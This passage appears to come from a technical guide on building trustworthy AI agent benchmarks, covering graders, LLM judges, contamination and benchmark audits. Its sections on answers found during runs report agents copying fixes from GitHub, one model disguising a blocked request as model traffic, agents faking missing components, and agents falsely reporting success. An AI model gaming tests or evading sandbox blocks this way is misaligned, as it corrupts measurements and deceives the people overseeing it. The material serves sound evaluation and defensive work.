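How serious this is depends on what the programs are for. Programmers sometimes write such code for a single input size because it runs faster. If that is acceptable, a failure on other shapes is not an error. The instruction should state which shapes, data types and memory layouts the program must support, and the tests should cover all of them.

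### End-to-end tests

SWE-Lancer uses end-to-end tests, which operate a complete application as a user would, for example by logging in, submitting a form and checking the page that follows. These tests are less likely than unit tests to require a particular function name, because users never see function names. But they cover only the paths that someone thought to test, so an application can pass even if it crashes when a user leaves a form field empty.

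Timing is a typical reason for a test to fail a correct solution. SWE-Lancer's tests have fixed time limits, so a correct program may fail on a slow computer. The risk grows with the number of tests in a task. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a correct solution fails at least one of them 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). A test is less likely to fail this way if it waits for a particular event, such as a confirmation message, instead of a fixed number of seconds.

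### Comparing states, and the correction of CVE-Bench

For tasks that change something, the grader can compare the final files or database records with the expected ones, so the agent may take any route and describe its work in any words. The builder has to decide which parts of the state to compare. WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts that the task should change, so an agent that books the right meeting but deletes another could pass. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that OSWorld does not check how the agent reached the final state. If the route matters, for example because the agent should ask before paying, the grader has to check the trajectory as well.

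Comparing the whole state catches unwanted changes but can also fail an agent for harmless ones, such as a new timestamp. The builder should exclude harmless changes from the comparison and list every end state that counts as success. The expected state must also differ from the starting state. Otherwise an agent can pass by doing nothing, as in the τ-bench tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

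Some graders check for a trace of an action instead of its result. WebArena Verified, a repaired version of WebArena, has audited reference answers and graders that always give the same verdict for the same run, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). For some tasks, these graders check for a particular browser request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested Baya, an agent that can use a website's programming interface instead. Baya can create the forum post a task asks for without sending the browser request, so the grader does not count the task as a success. For such tasks, the paper went back to checking the outcome.

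A trace can also appear without the result. Zhu and colleagues found this problem when they applied their checklist to CVE-Bench. Its grader counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command never ran. Agents could therefore pass without carrying out the attack, which inflated their measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues corrected the check, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

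They list this fault under the item that requires the ground truth to include every state that success can produce. But the grader accepted a state that could also occur without success. A builder should therefore ask whether each check could reject a successful run or accept a failed one.

### Quality scores

Some tasks have no finished state, so their results can only be judged as better or worse. In MLE-bench, an agent builds a machine learning model for a past competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, and the model's score is compared with the human leaderboard. The leaderboard gives the benchmark's builders an existing standard for judging how good the result is.

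If a benchmark rewards a program only for speed, an agent can score well by skipping part of the calculation, so the program must pass a correctness test before its speed counts. Pass marks can exaggerate small differences. If the pass mark is 90% accuracy, an agent at 89.9% fails and one at 90.1% passes, even though their work is almost equal and chance may decide which one passes. It is usually better to publish the score itself and use a pass mark only where the difference between passing and failing matters to users.

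### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge reads the instruction, the result and often the trajectory, then gives a verdict. It can recognise a good summary or a polite refusal, which code cannot. Its errors are harder to predict than a test's, so its usefulness depends on measuring those errors.

Plain agreement with people is a poor measure. If 80% of runs fail, a judge that fails everything agrees with people 80% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

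κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The useless judge has a κ of 0, and a perfect one has a κ of 1. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring how often the judge accepts wrong work (the false-pass rate), because this can be high even when overall accuracy is high. If 90% of runs succeed, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but has a false-pass rate of 100%.

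Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured three judges of web agents: two existing ones, called WebVoyager and WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier. These are the results on 106 runs that outside annotators had labelled:

| Judge | Underlying model | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
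| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

An agent that really solves half its tasks would score 74% with the first of these judges and 38.5% with the last. Both older judges were stricter with the newer model, which reduced false passes but increased false fails.

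The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (κ of 0.53 to 0.57). Its false-pass rate was 1% on a second set of 140 runs, but Rosset and colleagues had used those runs to develop it, so the 8% rate is the better estimate. The false-fail rates are rough because the accuracy figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded.

Other judges have done much worse. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge had to decide whether agents had broken a company's policies. On 207 cases where the human annotators agreed with each other, the judge reported violations in 77%, while the annotators reported them in 20%. The judge missed only four violations but raised 121 false alarms, so it agreed with the annotators in about 40% of cases.

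A judge can also be consistently wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, mostly on which of two answers was better. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, almost always repeated its verdict, with a reliability of 0.992, but it was also the most influenced by which answer came first. Checking for this bias means swapping the order of the answers, because repeating the same question cannot reveal it.

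Norman and colleagues also warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a popular set of such comparisons, corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, because at their estimate of one third, 85% agreement would still give a κ of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which they leave out of the 85% but seem to include in κ. Anyone who compares published agreement figures should check which cases they cover.

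### Validating a judge before use

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Write the criteria from the instruction alone, before looking at any runs. Rosset and colleagues found that models added requirements the task never stated, or penalised one mistake under several criteria. Better criteria accounted for about half of their gain in κ.
2. Sample runs from every agent in the comparison, with enough successes and failures to measure both kinds of error. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the sample was 20 runs from each of five agent set-ups.
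3. Have at least two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts did this with exactly the information that the judge had.
4. Calculate the false-pass rate and false-fail rate for each agent, along with κ for the judge and for the people.
5. Run the judge at least three times on the same runs. If it compares two answers, swap their order as well.
6. Try to fool it with an empty reply, a false claim of success, and text that tells the judge to pass the work.
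7. Repeat the validation after any change to the judge's model or instructions.

The third step matters because a judge's reasoning can influence people. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's explanations, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected oversights, but labels that people give after reading a judge's explanation are no longer independent of the judge.

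If human graders often disagree, the criteria are probably too vague, and narrower questions can help. For *OSWorld-Pro*, annotators decided for each step which part of the task the agent was working on and whether it made progress. Their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

The judge should also have evidence beyond the agent's own account, such as a screenshot or database record of a booking, because the agent's closing message may report a booking that doesn't exist.

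*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that builders should use a judge's measured error rate to correct the score, not just report it. This is right in principle, but the correction needs many labels. Suppose people label 100 successes and 100 failures for each of the agents A and B above. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected scores a margin of error of about 7 points for A and 4 for B, even with an unlimited number of tasks. These margins are too wide to confirm B's real lead of 5 points. If A's false-pass rate were 2% instead of 20%, the same number of labels would give A a margin of about 4 points, so it is often better to improve the grader before collecting more labels.

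## Keeping answers out of training data and out of reach during the test

A correct grader will still pass an agent that saw the answer before the test or looked it up during the test, so a benchmark builder has to guard against both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to evaluation material before testing, which covers only the first case.

### How answers reach an agent

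The task and its solution may be in the model's training data. SWE-bench's issues, fixes and tests were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, and publishing the benchmark created more copies. *TensorBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on a numerical computing framework, warns that trajectories and successful patches can also enter later training data. A model that has memorised a fix can reproduce it without finding the bug.

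The training data may also contain related material, such as a project's release notes. OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its reasoning and attributed it to Django 4.1 or 4.2. The model had information about later changes to the project, which nobody working on a new request would have. This differs from knowing a library well, which is a real skill and not necessarily contamination.

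Finally, an agent may look the answer up during the run, on the web or in files left in its environment. This can happen even if the task is newer than the model.

### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI tested how much GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview remembered of SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question them about every task. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to question each model. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, and adapt its approach to earlier answers.

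After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.
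- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment in the code word for word.
- GPT-5.2, given an identifier and part of a sentence, produced the new condition in a fix to Django's login code.

Gemini's reply is the clearest evidence of a memorised fix. Claude quoted lines that the fix deleted. Those lines had been in Astropy's public code, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's reply as the exact reference fix, but the model put the condition a few lines too early. Its version would reject a login that supplies the username under another name.

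OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks with strong contamination or estimate the effect on scores. It ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, and found fewer and milder cases. No model reproduced a complete fix there. This makes it less likely that the models were just guessing well on SWE-bench Verified. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) had already reported a similar contrast. According to a summary in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

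In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing contamination and flawed tests, and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified kept rising. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, on a now-archived leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models. OpenAI's review had found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of those. The score alone doesn't show whether the model knew details that the task descriptions leave out or the flaws were easier to overcome than the reviewers thought.

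### What recall proves about a score

If a model recites a fix, it has seen the fix, but it might have solved the task anyway. The effect on the score is

inflation = share of tasks recalled × (pass rate with recall − pass rate without it),

where both pass rates refer to the recalled tasks.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of benchmark tasks that models could recall. They gave each model a task's identifier and a small part of its description, then revealed more of the description round by round. Human experts judged whether each reply contained details that the model had not been given. Every model recalled parts of the patch or tests for more than 18% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

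Suppose a model recalls 18% of the tasks and passes all of those. Recall adds 9 percentage points to its score (0.18 × 0.5) if it would have passed half of them anyway, but only 1.8 points if it would have passed 90%. The effect is largest on tasks with unfair tests, which a model can hardly pass without inside knowledge. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass because they had this knowledge.

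Chen and colleagues also report clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks. This figure is less convincing because it includes replies that only named the right file or function, which a model may be able to work out from the issue.

A model may benefit from having seen a solution in training even if it doesn't reproduce it word for word. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful patches with the original ones and found them too different for verbatim memorisation, but it acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember where a bug is and write its own fix.

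Developers can also leave out tasks that a model may have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores. This is reasonable for a single model, but if two companies exclude different tasks, their scores are no longer comparable. A comparison should use only the tasks that neither company flagged.

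### Canary strings and locked files

A canary string is a long random sequence, such as "EVAL-CANARY-8d1f47c2b09e", that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark. Before training, a developer searches the training data for the string and removes every document that contains it. The string can also reveal a leak. If a model is given the first half and correctly produces the second, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contains the string.

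Canary strings are easy to add, but they work only if developers filter out text that contains them. They also fail when someone copies a task without the string, for example into a blog post. They would offer little protection for SWE-bench, because the original GitHub pages don't contain the string.

A builder can also publish the tasks in a password-protected archive and give the password on the download page. People can open it easily, while a web crawler normally collects only the unreadable archive. The protection ends when a user unpacks the files and posts them elsewhere. OpenAI recommends both measures for public benchmarks. Builders should also apply them to published trajectories, which can contain complete solutions.

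### Private and privately written tasks

With a private test set, the builder keeps the tasks and runs every evaluation. This prevents the copying that follows publication, but it doesn't help if the answers are already public. If the tasks are old GitHub issues, for example, a model may have already seen them.

The stronger version is to have experts write new tasks. OpenAI's example is GDPval, where professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

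ExpertCrowd-SWE applies this approach to programming. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, wrote 100 requests for changes to software projects they knew well. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and they kept their solutions unpublished. An engineer could, for example, start from an issue that a project had never resolved and write the first solution. Of the 39 engineers who contributed, 17 wrote the tasks in the final set.

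Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets. They used software to search for matching code versions and similar wording, and a language model to review the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, although some tasks concern the same part of a program as a public task.

This work doesn't remove every way for answers to leak. The projects are public, so models have probably trained on their code. A project's own programmers may also make the same change later, so Vrdoljak and colleagues monitor for this.

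Private tasks also stop being completely private when the builder tests a model through its developer's online service, because the prompts pass through the developer's computers. The builder therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't keep the tasks or train on them.

### Tasks newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on a task that did not exist when its training ended. LiveCodeBench therefore adds new programming puzzles as they come out. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which does the same with issues from complete software projects.

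*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) also collects such issues. Its pipeline finds resolved GitHub issues, has a language model write installation instructions, and applies the same fail-to-pass check as SWE-bench. It produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and the first benchmark used 294 of them. By June 2026 the leaderboard's collection had grown to 860 tasks, with new ones added by month (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*).

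The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes tasks older than the model's release. This rule is cautious because training ends before release, so a task from the weeks in between may trigger the mark even though the model never saw it.

The main drawback is that each batch is small and soon gets old. In spring 2026, SWE-rebench (2026) listed results on 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 65.3%, and the ten best systems were within 5.3 points of one another. With only 57 tasks, the top score has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the order of those ten is unreliable. When a new model comes out, the builder needs another batch and has to run the older models on it too.

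### A comparison of older and newer tasks

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified and on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that are newer than the model. It solved 46.8% of the 500 older tasks and 17.3% of the newer ones, a gap of 29.5 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.468 × 0.532 ÷ 500 + 0.173 × 0.827 ÷ 110) = 0.042, or 4.2 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 38 points. Chance in task selection cannot explain a gap this large.

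But the newer tasks may be harder. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench relies mainly on automatic checks. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be badly described or unsolvable, which would lower scores even without contamination.

A fairer comparison uses older and newer tasks from the same pipeline, and adds a control model that is older than both sets. Badertdinov and colleagues' results allow this for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025:

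| Model | Tasks from January 2025 | Tasks from March–April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 points |

The DeepSeek model came out before either set of tasks and did slightly better on the newer set, so the newer tasks don't seem harder in general. That makes the drop in GPT-4.1's score more suspicious. However, most of the March and April tasks also predate GPT-4.1's release, so the newer set may not be completely free of contamination.

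The published standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because they cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks, and the two sets contain different tasks. They imply a margin of error of about 2.6 points for GPT-4.1's fall. The reported percentages imply about 117 tasks in the first set and 105 in the second, so the margin could be as large as 12 points and the fall may be due to chance. Detecting an effect of a few points this way requires more than a thousand tasks in each set.

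### Rewritten tasks

A builder can also keep an old task and change its appearance. Chen and colleagues' system, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders definitions within a file, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. It might rename Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, for example. When the system changes the code, it runs the tests to confirm that the bug is still there and that everything else still works. A random seed controls the changes, so each evaluation can use a different version.

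| Model and tasks | Original | Rewritten | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% |

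Rewording the issue alone lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. Asking a language model to rephrase the task descriptions is the easiest form of rewriting, but these results suggest that it gives little protection.

Part of the drop may be unrelated to memory, because renaming may make any project harder to understand. A programmer can infer what the code does from the name `QuerySet` but not from `LedgerSuite`. Chen and colleagues reply that rewriting left the score on newer tasks unchanged. This is a weak test, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110. If rewriting had reduced its successes by a quarter, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and random variation could mask a difference that small. The number of actions is better evidence, since it rose by 76% on the familiar tasks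 and only 8% on the newer ones.

The results also help explain the 29.5-point gap in the dated comparison. Even after rewriting, GPT-5.4-mini's solve rate was 18 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer tasks. Some familiarity may remain after rewriting, but the difference suggests that much of the gap exists because the newer tasks are harder.

Rewriting must also preserve the information that an agent needs. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced detailed issue descriptions with short requests like those users write, and all seven models solved fewer tasks. The lower scores help predict performance on real requests, but they do not measure memorisation, because the rewriting removed information as well as familiar wording.

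### Tasks generated from a program

If a program generates the tasks, as in A²utoLPBench, the builder can replace them before every evaluation. For example, the program could use a random seed to create a shop's orders, returns and payments. The task is to find which customer is owed the largest refund, and the program calculates the correct answer from the data it created. A new seed changes the names and amounts, so memorising an answer from an earlier version doesn't help.

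The builder should choose the generator's seed after the models in the comparison are final and keep it private until the runs are over. Writing and checking the generator takes the most effort.

A model can still learn the form of a task even if each test uses new seeds. A model trained on thousands of refund problems may do well on the next one and still be poor at other accounting work. The builder can limit this by also changing the rules and the structure of the data, but each change needs another round of checks.

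### Answers found during the run

In late 2025, the US standards agency NIST described cheating in agent evaluations as any solution that goes against the evaluator's intention, even if the instructions don't forbid it or the model didn't understand the intention. This is the right definition for measurement, because looking up an answer innocently distorts a score as much as doing it deliberately. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that do the work as intended.

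In one example from NIST, Scale AI found that models were searching the web for benchmark answers. Their performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. In another example, agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about later versions of the code in the project's history, which was stored in their own environment.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model solved 351 of the 731 tasks with fixes copied word for word from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks.

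The model therefore lost 114 successes, or about 16 points. If Dan and colleagues had marked every copied solution as a failure, it would have lost 48 points. When reviewers find copying, the builder should rerun the task with the source blocked, because the agent may be able to solve it without copying.

Deleting later versions from the project history is simple and has little effect on the task. Blocking the web takes more care. If a builder blocks only a list of sites, an agent may find the same material elsewhere. Dan and colleagues instead block everything except the connection to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to the model, and the system blocked it.

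Some agents also have a web search tool that runs on the developer's computers, so a block on the agent's container doesn't affect it. The builder has to switch this tool off separately, as SWE-rebench does for Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no setting to turn it off, so the maintainers checked by hand that its runs hadn't relied on web searches beyond the task's own GitHub project.

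Blocking internet access breaks tasks that need a download, unless the builder installs the software in advance. In a few of Dan and colleagues' runs, agents that couldn't download a component made a fake one, which passed until the grader ran in a clean container. An offline test also can't measure how well an agent uses documentation on the web, unless the builder includes saved copies of the pages.

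Reviewing trajectories catches what the blocks miss. A program can search them for visits to code-hosting sites, downloads of the task's own project, and commands that read later versions of the code. A person or a judge model should then read the flagged runs, because a visit doesn't prove that the agent found or used the answer. Dan and colleagues found that, with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

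None of these measures affects what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their public tasks are older than the models they tested, so their protocol stops models from looking up answers but not from recalling memorised ones. Memorisation may therefore have contributed to the best system's score of 99.4% on the revised tasks.

### Openness and secrecy

Some researchers argue that benchmarks should be public because outsiders can only find errors in tasks they can read. SWE-bench supports this argument, since outside teams found many of its weak tests and wrong grades. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, partly because agents had become strong enough to expose the faults. Such faults may last longer in a private benchmark. Epoch AI, for example, keeps most of FrontierMath's problems private and dealt with the many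 faulty ones only in June 2026.

The argument for keeping tasks secret is that public ones quickly become less useful. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models explain some of this rise and copying may explain some too, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed when the tasks are public.

Many builders therefore publish some tasks and hold back the rest. Vrdoljak and colleagues kept 76 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks private and released the other 24 with their environments, graders and results, so outsiders can study the method and rerun the public tasks. The team expects the public tasks to end up in training data, and plans to retire some periodically and add new ones.

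A public sample of this size gives only a little information about the hidden tasks. If the 24 tasks are a random selection and outsiders find no faults in them, up to 10 of the 76 hidden tasks could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample is even less informative if the builder picked the best tasks to publish.

Comparing scores on the two parts can also help detect contamination. If a new model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones. ExpertCrowd-SWE is too small to detect a modest effect. Judging by the spread of Claude Opus 5.5's scores across tasks, the gap would have to exceed about 11 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The public tasks may also just be easier, so the builder should check whether an older model shows the same gap, as in the dated comparison.

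A builder can make up for some of the lost scrutiny by letting a few outside reviewers read the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. After retiring a private task, the builder can publish it with its grader and past results. Outsiders can then find errors in old scores while the answers to current tasks stay private.

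## Auditing and repairing a finished benchmark

Stronger agents try things a benchmark's builder never thought of, so faults keep appearing after release. Finding these faults by hand takes specialists a lot of time, as it did in OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, so in 2026 several teams had language models read the files of finished benchmarks and report the faults they found.

### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

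*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) audited tasks from 168 benchmarks with Auto Benchmark Audit, a system made up of an evidence collector agent and an auditor agent. The evidence collector downloads a benchmark's files and writes a script that describes every task in the same format. Each description contains the instruction, the locations of the reference solution, tests and environment files, and notes on where to find the grading code. The shared format lets the auditor handle command-line tasks and multiple-choice questions in the same way.

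The auditor is Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It starts a new session for each task and has to open the files before it makes any claim about them. It looks for three types of issue:

- Instruction: the agent cannot tell from the instruction what would pass. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent sets up an emulator so that a program can send it key presses. The tests expect a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, but the instruction never mentions this path.
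- Environment: the container lacks something the task needs. For example, the instruction tells the agent to read a project's history with Git, but Git is not installed.
- Evaluation: the grader rejects right results, accepts wrong ones or uses a wrong answer. A question in MMMU-Pro, a test with images, asks what kind of place a painting was made for. The answer key has "royal palace", but the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, made for a convent in Florence.

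To rate severity, the auditor imagines giving five experienced developers only the instruction. If most would write a solution that passes the tests, the rating is 0, even if the work is very hard. A rating of 1 (minor) means a competent developer could work out what is missing with some effort, for example by consulting documentation, though some would reasonably interpret the instruction differently. A rating of 2 (major) means no expertise can replace the missing information, or the tests check something other than what the task requires. For every issue, the auditor cites the files that show it and suggests a repair.

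The auditor reads only the task files in static mode, and also reads recorded runs and their test results in trajectory mode. On eight benchmarks audited both ways, trajectory mode found major issues in 8.5 percentage points more tasks on average. Of the major issues it found, 53% also counted as major in static mode. A static audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

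### What it found in 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from benchmarks found in recent model announcements and in papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

| Domain | Tasks audited | With a major issue | With only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
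| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Text with images | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| All | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Mathematics benchmarks do best because a program can usually check a numerical answer, so most of their major issues come from unclear instructions. Safety benchmarks often use LLM judges or detailed scoring guides, and about half of their issues concern grading.

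The rates vary even more within a domain. Among the safety benchmarks, the auditor found major issues in 115 of the 116 PrefCleanBench tasks but in 6 of the 200 tasks it read from SAGE-Eval. When nearly every task has an issue, the cause may be a single fault in a shared grader or template that the builder could fix once for all of them. The overall rate depends on how many tasks came from each benchmark. Many benchmarks contributed 200, whether they had a few hundred tasks or more than a million.

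### How far to trust the 25.7%

Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings from static mode. They confirmed 73% under a strict standard and 91% under a looser one that also counts partly correct findings. If these rates held for every flagged task, the share of tasks with a major issue would be

25.7% × 0.73 = 18.8% (strict), or 25.7% × 0.91 = 23.4% (loose).

This is only a rough guide. With 56 findings, the 95% interval for the strict rate runs from about 60% to 83%, so sampling error alone could put the corrected share anywhere from 15.5% to 21.3%. The sample is also unrepresentative, because the 56 findings come from 12 well-known benchmarks that contain only about 5% of all the flagged tasks. None of the 12 is in medicine or safety, which together account for 38% of the flagged tasks. If only half of the flags in those two domains were right, and 73% of those elsewhere, the corrected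 share would be 16.6%.

Counting by task rather than by finding raises the estimate. The reviewers judged individual findings, but the 25.7% is a percentage of tasks. Flagged tasks have 1.6 major findings on average, and a task is faulty if any one of them is correct.

The audit also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed changes to 22 tasks without seeing the audit's results. Wang and colleagues identified 21 faults in these tasks that could affect an agent. In trajectory mode, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, the auditor found 14 of the 21 (66.7%), or 17 under the looser standard. One fault it missed was in the `fix-git` task, where files left in the container let an agent cheat.

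Dividing the strict estimate by this detection rate gives 28% (18.8% ÷ 0.667), slightly above the original figure. But the two rates come from different modes, models and benchmarks, so the result is not a reliable estimate. The calculation only shows that missed faults could outweigh false alarms.

On SWE-bench Verified they probably do. The static audit found major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks and minor ones in another 36, while OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in about 82. A builder can conclude from the 25.7% figure that serious faults are common, but has to check a particular benchmark to learn its rate.

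### Why scores rise when flagged tasks are removed

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing any set of tasks raises the average if agents did worse on those tasks than on the rest.

The leading system on SWE-bench Verified, for example, went from 79.2% to 90.8% when Wang and colleagues dropped every task flagged with a major or minor issue in trajectory mode. The published percentages imply that they dropped about 100 of the 500 tasks. The system had passed 396 tasks, including about 33 of those dropped, which leaves about 363 passes out of 400, or 90.8%. The score would also rise if the dropped tasks were sound but hard, so the increase does not show that the flags are right.

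In trajectory mode, the auditor also sees which tests an agent failed, so it might just flag whatever agents fail. To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted the audited tasks by whether the agent had passed and whether the auditor had reported a major issue. If the auditor only followed the results, almost all the flags would be on failed tasks. Instead, a noticeable share were on tasks the agent had passed, and on some benchmarks this share was larger than in static mode.

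This rules out an auditor that just repeats the score, but not one that is partly influenced by it. If the auditor flagged 10% of passed tasks and 40% of failed ones, the difference could arise because faulty tasks cause failures or because seeing a failure makes the auditor more likely to flag a task. The overlap with static mode is better evidence, since an auditor that never saw a run also found about half of the major issues. A direct test would be to show the auditor the agent's work but hide the result.

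Removing the flagged tasks also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Verified. The top three systems kept their places, but a system built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 15th to 7th, and one built on Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 5th to 13th. The two were only about two passes apart on the remaining tasks. The Claude 4 Sonnet system had been ahead because it passed about 34 of the flagged tasks, compared with 22 for the other. If the flags are right, those extra passes may reflect luck or memory of the real fix as much as skill.

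### Audits of task files and audits of successful runs

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which puts a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment into a single prompt and asks a model to look for contradictions between them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, it found twelve faults that the benchmark's makers later confirmed, although they and nine specialists had already reviewed the tasks in several rounds. In one task, the instruction names a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution reads a different file, sampled 100 times a second. Another task asks for drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader looks for their ordinary names.

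The audit found those 12 faults, so they can't be used to estimate how many BenchGuard missed. A better test uses 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had corrected 24 separate problems in these tasks. They worked independently of BenchGuard, although several of BenchGuard's creators belong to Phylo, the company that published the corrected tasks. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the 24 problems. Five models together found 20 (83.3%) for less than $15.

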